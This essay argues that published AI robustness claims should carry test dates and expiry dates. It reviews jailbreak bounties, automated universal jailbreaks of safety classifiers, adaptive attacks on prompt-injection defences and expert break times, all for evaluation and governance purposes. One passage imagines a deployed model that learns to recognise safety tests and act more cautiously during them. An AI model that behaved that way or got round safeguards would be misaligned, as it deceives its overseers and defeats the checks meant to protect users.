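# Expiry dates for AI safety claims and the new attacks that should force reassessment

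## Safety claims and the attacks that overturn them

A safety claim is a published statement that a named AI system, under stated conditions, does not pose or enable a stated harm. Developers of large AI models make such claims in the documents that accompany a release. Many concern robustness, meaning how well a model's protections hold when somebody deliberately tries to get past them. A robustness claim can be accurate when published and wrong a few weeks later because somebody has found a new attack, while the document stays online unchanged. One possible remedy is for the claimant to set an expiry date, which is a day or a kind of event after which the claim lapses unless a new test has confirmed it.

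Anthropic's January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a new filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it, the company reported "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", meaning no single technique that drew out forbidden answers across many different requests. On 17 February the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the bar in its own prize competition. UK AISI did not specify in the announcement which generation of the filter it had broken, but the track record it gave for the filter matches the older generation's.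 In October 2026, Anthropic's page still carried the January claim and did not mention the attack, so a customer could not tell from it whether the claim still held.

### The documents and their readers

Robustness claims appear in several kinds of document. The most familiar is the system card, or model card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers a family of three models. It reports how often they produce forbidden content, how well they resist attack, what they can do in biology and hacking, and what outside testers found. OpenAI describes the card as a report of work it did before deployment, but the card also has a change log, and one passage on automated testing is dated 3 August. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ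 from the figures it gave at launch, so a model can change while its name and original card stay the same.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A typical commitment is to add security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical, and the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It released them because it judged that its safeguards reduced those risks sufficiently. The release decision therefore depends heavily on the claim that the safeguards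 are robust, and a successful attack on them would weaken the case for release. Few outsiders check whether companies keep to their frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues note that no standardised external audit exists.

Evaluation reports give the results of particular tests run by the developer or an outside body. UK AISI examined both the hacking skills and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* distinguishes tests of what a model can do before protections are added from tests of whether the protections work, and urges companies to publish both. A new jailbreak may invalidate findings about the protections, but it doesn't affect findings about what the model can do without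 them.

The safety case is the most demanding format. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* follows a British defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument has to spell out how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, so a reader can in principle see which step a new attack weakens. In 2024 UK AISI thought it was not yet possible to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those available then, and it set out to produce partial sketches instead.

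People outside the company use all of these claims. An individual user or a business that builds a product on a model has to decide what to trust it with, and can seldom run a serious attack on it first. Policymakers, as Bengio and colleagues observe, also have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the protections work. Governments still act on reports about robustness. In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak prompted the US government to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Other laboratories use the claims too. FAR.AI, a research organisation, launched a proposed minimum standard for safeguards along with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and built the standard entirely from defences that developers already run. A laboratory that adopts a rival's defence because of a published result also takes on any weakness that somebody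 later finds in it.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block any that look harmful. They reserve some capabilities for customers whose identity they have checked, and they search past traffic for suspicious patterns. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that none of these layers gives perfect protection, but argues that together they make misuse very difficult, an approach called "defence in depth". A published score may describe only one layer. For example, OpenAI ran the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.6 card on the model without the full set of safeguards that protect the public service.

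Red-teaming means attacking a system to find gaps in its defenses. Companies do it with their own staff, hired specialists, government institutes and, increasingly, other AI models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find such gaps. Anthropic has also run a bounty on classifiers it had not yet deployed, to learn of failures before the public did.

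These testers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it gets through only requests of that kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because an attacker can reuse one at each step of a long project.

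There is no fixed test for a "universal" jailbreak, however. In an early bounty on a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic gave 183 active participants a list of ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The public challenge that followed in February 2025 had eight levels. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced in a post reproduced by The Decoder (2025) that someone had passed all eight but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found". HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that, by the end, one team among the 339 participants had passed every level with a universal jailbreak and another had done so with what the organisers called a borderline-universal one.

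A report of a jailbreak does not by itself refute a claim that no universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic's own testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the January 2026 system, which was consistent with the company's claim. People also disagree about whether a given trick counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the company denied that it was a real jailbreak.

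### The argument for expiry dates

The case for putting an expiry date on a robustness claim rests on four premises, each open to doubt. Together they support the conclusion that the claimant, not the reader, should have to check whether the claim still holds.

A robustness result holds only against the attacks that somebody tried. The value of a finding such as "no universal jailbreak found" depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools. UK AISI argues that in a safety case, a red team's failure to break something is good evidence only if there are separate reasons to think the team capable and well motivated. Human attackers had one full success against the older Constitutional Classifiers in more than 3,700 hours, but that record was a poor guide to how the classifiers would fare against an automated method.

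Tests give some support to predictions about untried attacks. If skilled people competing for a cash prize fail for thousands of hours, a casual criminal will probably fail too. UK AISI needed months to develop its attack and withheld some of the details, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the work even with the institute's help. Anthropic had designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people with less skill and time. This evidence supports a claim about how much effort an attacker of a given skill would need, but it doesn't show that no successful attack exists. Estimates of effort also go out of date. Once UK AISI had its method, a run against Constitutional Classifiers cost about $330.

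The second premise is that the number of attacks grows. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that defenders had made real headway by January 2026 and that a stronger attack method arrived the next month. UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested. But old attacks also stop working. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, tests each model against jailbreaks that have worked before. It counted 11 that worked on Fable 5, and it describes the trend across models this way: "The door keeps closing. It just never latches." Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time UK AISI needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

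These trends are good news about newer models, and they weaken any suggestion that defence is hopeless. They weaken the case for expiry dates less, because one new attack of the relevant kind is enough to refute a claim that there are none, whether or not the total number of working attacks rises. An old attack can also matter less over time. Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale for jailbreak severity measures what an attacker gains relative to the tools available at the time. It gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before the flaw was public but would score zero today, when every scanner detects it. A reassessment may therefore find that a claim has become safer to rely on, so reaching an expiry date should not imply that the claim has failed.

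The third premise is that readers take an undated claim as a description of the present. There is little evidence on this. In June, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes widely about language models, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks known since 2023, and pointed to the January post on classifiers as relevant. He noted the month of the post, so he knew how old it was, but he still used it to help answer a question about the situation in June.

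Professional readers probably already know that a system card describes launch day, and developers often make this plain. Anthropic wrote in its June post that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 "at the time of writing". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said that someone would probably find one eventually and that it had given the same warning at launch. But knowing that a claim is five months old does not tell readers whether it is still true, and those who discount every old claim equally will reject sound ones too. Readers also can't assume that a card describes only launch day, because companies do amend their cards. Someone who sees an August addition to a July document may reasonably suppose that the company has reviewed the rest, when it may only have added a paragraph.

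Finally, the claimant can usually learn of a relevant attack and retest against it more easily than the reader can, and a company that already does this work only needs to publish the result. UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publication and has worked with both on defences, while the public got neither code nor the text of any working attack. Anthropic has set up a channel for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and in June it was creating a team to monitor such channels around the clock. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again.

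Whoever makes a safety claim is usually, but not always, best placed to retest it. A developer can be the last to get the details of an attack. In June 2026 the US government knew of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 but, by Anthropic's account, had given the company only verbal evidence of it. Outsiders can also sometimes test cheaply. In July FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. A company may also have little commercial reason to look hard for proof that its own claim has failed, which is an argument for having someone else do the retest, though not for leaving it to each customer. The assumption that the claimant should retest is weakest when the claimant is an outside evaluator, because an institute that had early access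 to a model for a few weeks may be unable to test it again unless the developer agrees to restore access.

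## What a dated claim has to state

Anyone who retests a safety claim has to know exactly what the claimant tested and when. "Fable 5 resists jailbreaks" is too vague to check. A checkable claim states the versions of the model and its safeguards, and the setting in which people use the model. It describes the kind of attacker the testers imitated, the access they had, the effort they spent and the result. It also states the claimant's conclusion, which usually goes further than the result.

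### The parts of a claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, shows how much can depend on each part. The two products have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos 5 lacks some safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Much of the evidence on how well Fable 5 resists hacking requests came from a public bounty on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with similar safeguards. People made about 100,000 attempts in that bounty, while the private bounty on Fable 5 itself had received only 2,000. Anthropic notes that the two sets of safeguards differ because each includes a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and works only for the model it was trained on.

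The safeguard version matters as much. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, developed a jailbreak on an earlier version of the safeguards, then took five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. A reader told only that the jailbreak broke "the safeguards", or that they resisted it for five days, would not know which version was meant.

The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). On claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, it responded appropriately 96% of the time. A business that relied on the claude.ai figure for a product built on the API would be badly misled.

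What testers can find depends on their access. Participants in the Fable 5 bounties could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks. Hours of effort are also hard to compare. UK AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and it warned against using the time it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models.

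By 5 June the public bounty had produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that breaking its hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That conclusion needs an expiry date because a later attack could make it false, whereas the bounty result will stay true. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and judged them strongest where an outsider could reconstruct the steps from a measured capability to the decision to release. A reader who knows those steps can tell which one a new attack invalidates.

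### Five dates

The date on a document's cover can mean five different things. The test dates are the days testers attacked the system. The attack cut-off date is the last day testers could have added a newly known attack to those tests. The coverage date is the day whose models and safeguards the document describes, and Anthropic's safety framework has a rule about it. The publication date is the day readers first see the document. The next review date is the day by which the claimant promises to recheck the claim.

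In the Fable 5 card, the first four dates are close together. The bounty figures run to 5 June, the results for Fable 5 with its safeguards describe "early June 2026", and Anthropic published on 9 June while UK AISI was still testing. Research papers can leave longer gaps. Anthropic's paper behind its January 2026 result gives dates for a trial on live traffic, from 1 December to 1 January, but not for the red-teaming. The claim then appeared word for word in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICLR, so anyone who cites the proceedings gives it a new publication date without any new test.

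The attack cut-off date can be much earlier than the test date. One of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a fixed set of hostile prompts written by attacker models. If OpenAI ran that set again tomorrow, the test would have a new date without including any newer attacks. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to the model's answers, which partly solves the problem, but an adaptive attacker still has only the methods its designers gave it.

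Developers already publish knowledge cut-offs for their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026, and users understand that the models may not know about later events. An attack cut-off would similarly show them that the tests may not cover later attacks. Readers have to infer this date for Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the method that UK AISI had published in February, so the cut-off for at least some of the tests must be later than that.

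### What makes each kind of claim stale

Safety claims fall into four kinds, and different events undermine each kind. A claim of inability is that a model could not do the harmful thing even with its safeguards removed. Such a claim becomes outdated when somebody gets better at elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts, more tools, extra training or longer runs. Even small changes can improve results. In one test of hacking skill, Anthropic added an automatic message that told Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and its average score rose from 10.44 to 10.75. UK AISI said that letting the model process more text would probably improve the results of its own hacking tests. As Samadi points out, OpenAI described the dangerous-capability tests of its earlier model o1 as a lower bound on the risk for this reason.

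A claim that safeguards are robust becomes outdated when somebody finds a new attack. Anthropic made a testable claim of this kind when it said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it did not say what would count as failure. UK AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours and, about two days later, one that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task. It could not reliably get the model through a complete long task. Whether the classifiers met Anthropic's expectation therefore depends on which kind of jailbreak counts as failure.

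A claim about the security of the weights states that nobody unauthorised can copy the model. Robustness claims depend on it, because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* stated that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled API only if OpenAI kept the weights secure. An intrusion makes a security claim out of date, and an intrusion at another company with similar defences can do the same. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, exposed weaknesses. It later added encryption and stricter access rules for stored copies of Astra. Theft of the weights is also harder to repair than a jailbreak, because the developer cannot patch a stolen copy.

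The last kind is a claim of good behaviour, meaning that the model will not cause serious harm on its own initiative. New findings about the model can overturn it without any attacker. In June, Anthropic assessed the risk from misaligned behaviour by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, cited that assessment and added that the new model showed no new concerning tendencies. On 1 September, in the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised the risk from very low to low because disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests had made it less certain. This small change also weakened a premise of the July card for Opus 5. A claim that rests on an older one should therefore state the dates of both.

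### Changes that need no attacker

A developer can make its own claim obsolete by updating the product. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed the safeguard that limits help with building advanced AI models, so that an Opus model now takes over when the safeguard triggers. It recorded the change and rewrote the relevant passages. Without those revisions, the card's description would have been wrong even though nobody had attacked the system. Anthropic says in the card that it updates system prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, so the name "Fable 5" does not identify the whole system that testers examined.

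A system can also change while its version number stays the same. While developing its classifiers, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and it warned that a configuration error can make even a perfect classifier useless. The tested model may also differ slightly from the released one. According to Samadi, OpenAI cautioned that it had tested a near-final version of o1 and that the released version might perform differently.

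Developers sometimes change what they mean to block, too. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted. Some requests that would have counted as jailbreaks in June are therefore ordinary use in September, so the two models' jailbreak counts do not measure quite the same thing. The old test no longer describes the updated system, so the status of the claim is "unknown" until somebody retests the system, even though the update may well have made it safer.

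This is manageable as long as updates come one at a time. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if they did not. Developers currently freeze a model's weights before they test and release it, so users get the model that the evaluators saw. Saved memories and uploaded documents do not alter the weights. The essay's example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Most people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. It picks up knowledge of software exploits from security researchers. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees one.

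Such a model has no natural version number, since every conversation may change it slightly. Testing it more often would help only partly, because the model could also learn from the tests. The essay suggests automatically re-evaluating a model once it drifts past a set limit, logging what it has learned, and stating in each report how long the findings remain valid. Its author thought in January that such learning was still some way off for the most advanced models. If it arrives, the coverage date will matter more than the version number.

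### The January 2026 result as a dated record

Anthropic's January claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is a useful example because it is unusually well documented. The claim was about a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screened every conversation and passed suspicious ones, about 5.5% of live traffic, to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers had to find one technique that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They received API access, sample questions and the marking schemes for them, and the top reward was $35,000.

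Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions. The headline result used a stricter standard, which required answers to all eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The one "high-risk vulnerability" that testers found, after 30 hours, yielded answers to more than five of the eight. That is a majority, so it might well have counted as universal under the footnote's definition.

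If every attempt independently had the same chance p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance of seeing none in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With 198,000 attempts, that is about one success in every 66,000 attempts.

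The absence of universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts is, by itself, only weak evidence that the new system resists them better than the old one did. Anthropic's testers had made 695,000 attempts on its version of the previous generation of classifiers and found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. Anthropic had since raised the reward for universal jailbreaks, which makes their absence somewhat stronger evidence, but it had also replaced four of the eight questions, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

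The assumption of independence is also wrong. Anthropic estimated from its logs that the attempts took 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, which is too fast for each one to be a new idea. Testers were presumably sending many small variations of the same few ideas and learning from each reply, so the attempts provide much less information than 198,000 independent attempts would. If they had amounted to 200 separate ideas, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bound would be 3/200, or 1.5% of ideas. The average success rate of everyone who failed also doesn't predict how often an attacker who already has a working method would succeed.

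The most serious limit is that the bound covers only attempts like those already made. In Anthropic's paper, an intermediate version of the classifiers went through 569,000 bounty attempts without a universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of about 0.5 in 100,000, a third of the final system's. Yet expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

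The table below rewrites the January claim as a dated record. It is an illustration, not something Anthropic has published, and the entries marked "assumed" are invented to complete it.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Safeguard robustness |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (exact snapshot not given) |
| Safeguard | Constitutional Classifiers++, production version: probe on Sonnet 4.5 plus classifier built from Haiku 4.5 (no version number given) |
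| Setting | API; eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Attacker and access | Bounty participants with sample questions and marking schemes; top reward $35,000 |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Result | No jailbreak answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model; one answered more than five |
| Conclusion | People with similar skill, access and methods are unlikely to find a universal jailbreak without a long effort. No conclusion about new or automated methods |
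| Test dates | Not given |
| Attack cut-off date | 31 December 2025 (assumed) |
| Coverage date | 1 January 2026 (assumed, from the end of the live-traffic trial) |
| Publication date | January 2026 |
| Next review date | 1 April 2026 (assumed) |

A customer who read this record after UK AISI announced its attack in February would have seen that the attack was newer than the tests and not covered by the conclusion. Only a retest could have shown whether the classifiers would withstand the attack.

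### What model cards were meant to record, and what they record now

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a much shorter document than today's model cards, a record of one or two pages to accompany each trained model. It would give the model's date, so that readers could infer which techniques and data had been available. It would also give the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones, so that readers could match known bugs to the right version. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues also wanted a new card with every release, and they showed why by comparing two versions of a tool for detecting abusive comments. The first scored poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better.

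The model card template proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has no place for a test date, an attack cut-off or an expiry date. This made sense for their examples, a detector of smiles and a detector of abusive text, where the main worry was that a model would make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Such error rates can drift as the world changes, but they do not jump when somebody publishes a new attack. Mitchell and colleagues mentioned adversarial testing only as one of several tools that could complement the card. Writing a card for each release accounts for changes to the model, but not for better attacks on a model that stays the same.

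The cards of 2026 are far longer, and they record corrections better than they date tests. The Fable 5 card is more than 300 pages long and opens with a dated change log. On 25 June, for example, Anthropic changed the summary's description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. An earlier entry records a switch to American spelling. Neither entry mentions the reported jailbreak that led the US government to restrict access to the model that month, or how UK AISI's unfinished testing ended. The chapter on resistance to hacking requests dates the bounty figures but gives no version number for the safeguards.

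OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and amended it on three days that month. It corrected medical test scores distorted by a misconfiguration, and noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix. Six days after publication, it also narrowed a claim of good behaviour by adding that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. By the end of the month the card had appendices on two more models and on a new line of always-on agents, so its publication date no longer applied to everything in it. The section on jailbreaks gives no test dates and, as in the GPT-5.6 card, covers the model without its full safeguards.

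Wording can change between cards as well. In January and June, Anthropic reported on "universal" jailbreaks. In the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a term from its newer severity scale. A reader can't tell from these terms whether protection has improved, though the newer one may be a better measure of danger.

The closest thing to a review date in the Fable 5 card is Anthropic's promise to move quickly to update its defences if a universal jailbreak becomes public. That commits the company to changing the safeguards, but not to revising the card's claims about them.

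## How quickly claims of robustness go out of date

A sensible review date for a robustness claim depends on how long such claims usually last, and the evidence on this is patchy. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with stronger attacks, and UK AISI has recorded how many hours its experts need to break particular models. Neither kind of evidence directly measures how long a claim stays true after publication.

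### Published defences that later failed

The oldest evidence comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye and colleagues, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without making the model robust, and Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcame it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the paper appeared at a conference three months after ICLR. It was already online in February 2018, before ICLR met, so some of these claims were in doubt before they were presented.

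Researchers came to expect any serious test to include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate such attacks, because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence. If they were right, a company can't renew a robustness claim just by rerunning a standard script.

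Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party plants in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but new attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of older attacks but more than 95% of the new ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

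Nasr and colleagues stress that they used existing kinds of attack, applied with more care and computing power. Most of these twelve claims were therefore probably already false when they were published, and the original tests were too weak to reveal it. An expiry date would not have protected someone who relied on one in its first week. It might have helped later readers, since the papers on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching date from 2024 and the retest came out in October 2025.

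Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from their results what share of all defences would fail. The nine defences from ICLR 2018 are somewhat better evidence, since they represent one kind of defence at one conference. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take.

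### How long expert attackers need

UK AISI measures how much work a jailbreak takes by recording how long its experts need to find one. The universal jailbreaks described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The table gives the main times that UK AISI and Davies, one of its researchers, have made public.

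| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| The same unnamed model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
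| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer task, but no reliable completion |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, but it compares only two models, and the testers did different work on each. They found and used an already public weakness in the earlier model, but had to invent a jailbreak for the later one. Seven hours is therefore how long the first break took. If the inventor published the method and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

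The gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model reflects where the developer put its effort. Companies defend most heavily against biological misuse, so a claim about biology may hold long after a broader claim about the same model has failed. Break times also differ between providers. Davies said some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He called time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

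Attackers had previously found closed models difficult partly because they could not inspect the models' internals. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI published in February 2026, needs only the responses that an outside user can see. CNAS argues that the method "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", and cites the results on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The evidence is thin, because neither result shows that this method was responsible. Anthropic reports that when Trajectory Labs tried it on Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable 5's safeguards, the testers got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. They may have been less skilled with the method than its inventors.

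The GPT-5.5 result is also hard to interpret, because the six hours may apply to a different version from the one customers used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, announced the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after UK AISI found its jailbreak, but according to The Decoder, UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. UK AISI's times for Fable 5 are interim results from a short testing window.

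### Signs that defences are improving

Several other tests support UK AISI's view that the best-defended models have become much harder to break. 0DIN counted 130 old jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although its test of Fable 5 ended early because Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

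Some of this improvement is against attacks that developers already knew about. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all of those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Fewer successes with old jailbreaks are therefore stronger evidence of resistance to those jailbreaks than to new ones. A company that wants to renew a claim needs to test against both, as OpenAI did for Astra by retesting jailbreaks from earlier periods and running new searches with its latest automated attackers.

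The cautious classifiers that made Fable 5 robust also blocked harmless requests. Fable 5.1, released in September, was meant to block fewer of them, which might have made it easier to attack. Anthropic found that it resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, used an automated attacker on 200 queries and got useful information on two, both of which also had legitimate uses. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic reported no UK AISI test of Fable 5.1's robustness.

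More capable models are not automatically more robust. In data from a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI attributes the large gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. A robustness claim about one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor unless the developer has kept up that investment. Davies also said that each time defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue.

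### Why many public jailbreaks refute less than they seem to

News of a jailbreak can make a robustness claim look out of date when it still holds. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined examples that a researcher had published and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its conclusions don't settle the matter, but any fair judge would have to consider both objections.

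Accounts differ on which jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5. 0DIN attributed the order to a viral jailbreak by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, while CNAS pointed to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had broken the model. Anthropic called the reported weakness narrow, and the government said the report came from a highly credible partner. Both statements can be true, since a credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak.

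Davies attributes much of the confusion to uneven protection across subjects. A system card can accurately describe a model as robust against biological misuse even when people quickly post toxic outputs on other subjects. Those posts are valid complaints about the model, but they don't contradict the system card's claim.

Even careful testers can disagree about what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, all task-specific. Anthropic decided that its policy permitted everything the model had contributed. In four cases the testers got a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied critical parts. Someone who considers the policy too permissive might reasonably count those four as safeguard failures.

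### Measuring the lifetime of a claim

How long a robustness claim lasts depends on how often capable people attack the system, as well as on how long an expert needs to break it. If capable teams begin serious attempts at a rate of r per month and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the average wait before a successful attempt begins is 1/(r × q) months, and the attack itself then takes additional time. As an invented example, if a model takes six hours to break, but only one capable team tries every two months and half of the attempts succeed, the claim will last about four months on average. If another model takes five days to break, but ten teams try every week with the same success rate, its claim will last about a week. A claim about the weaker system can therefore last longer simply because fewer people attack it.

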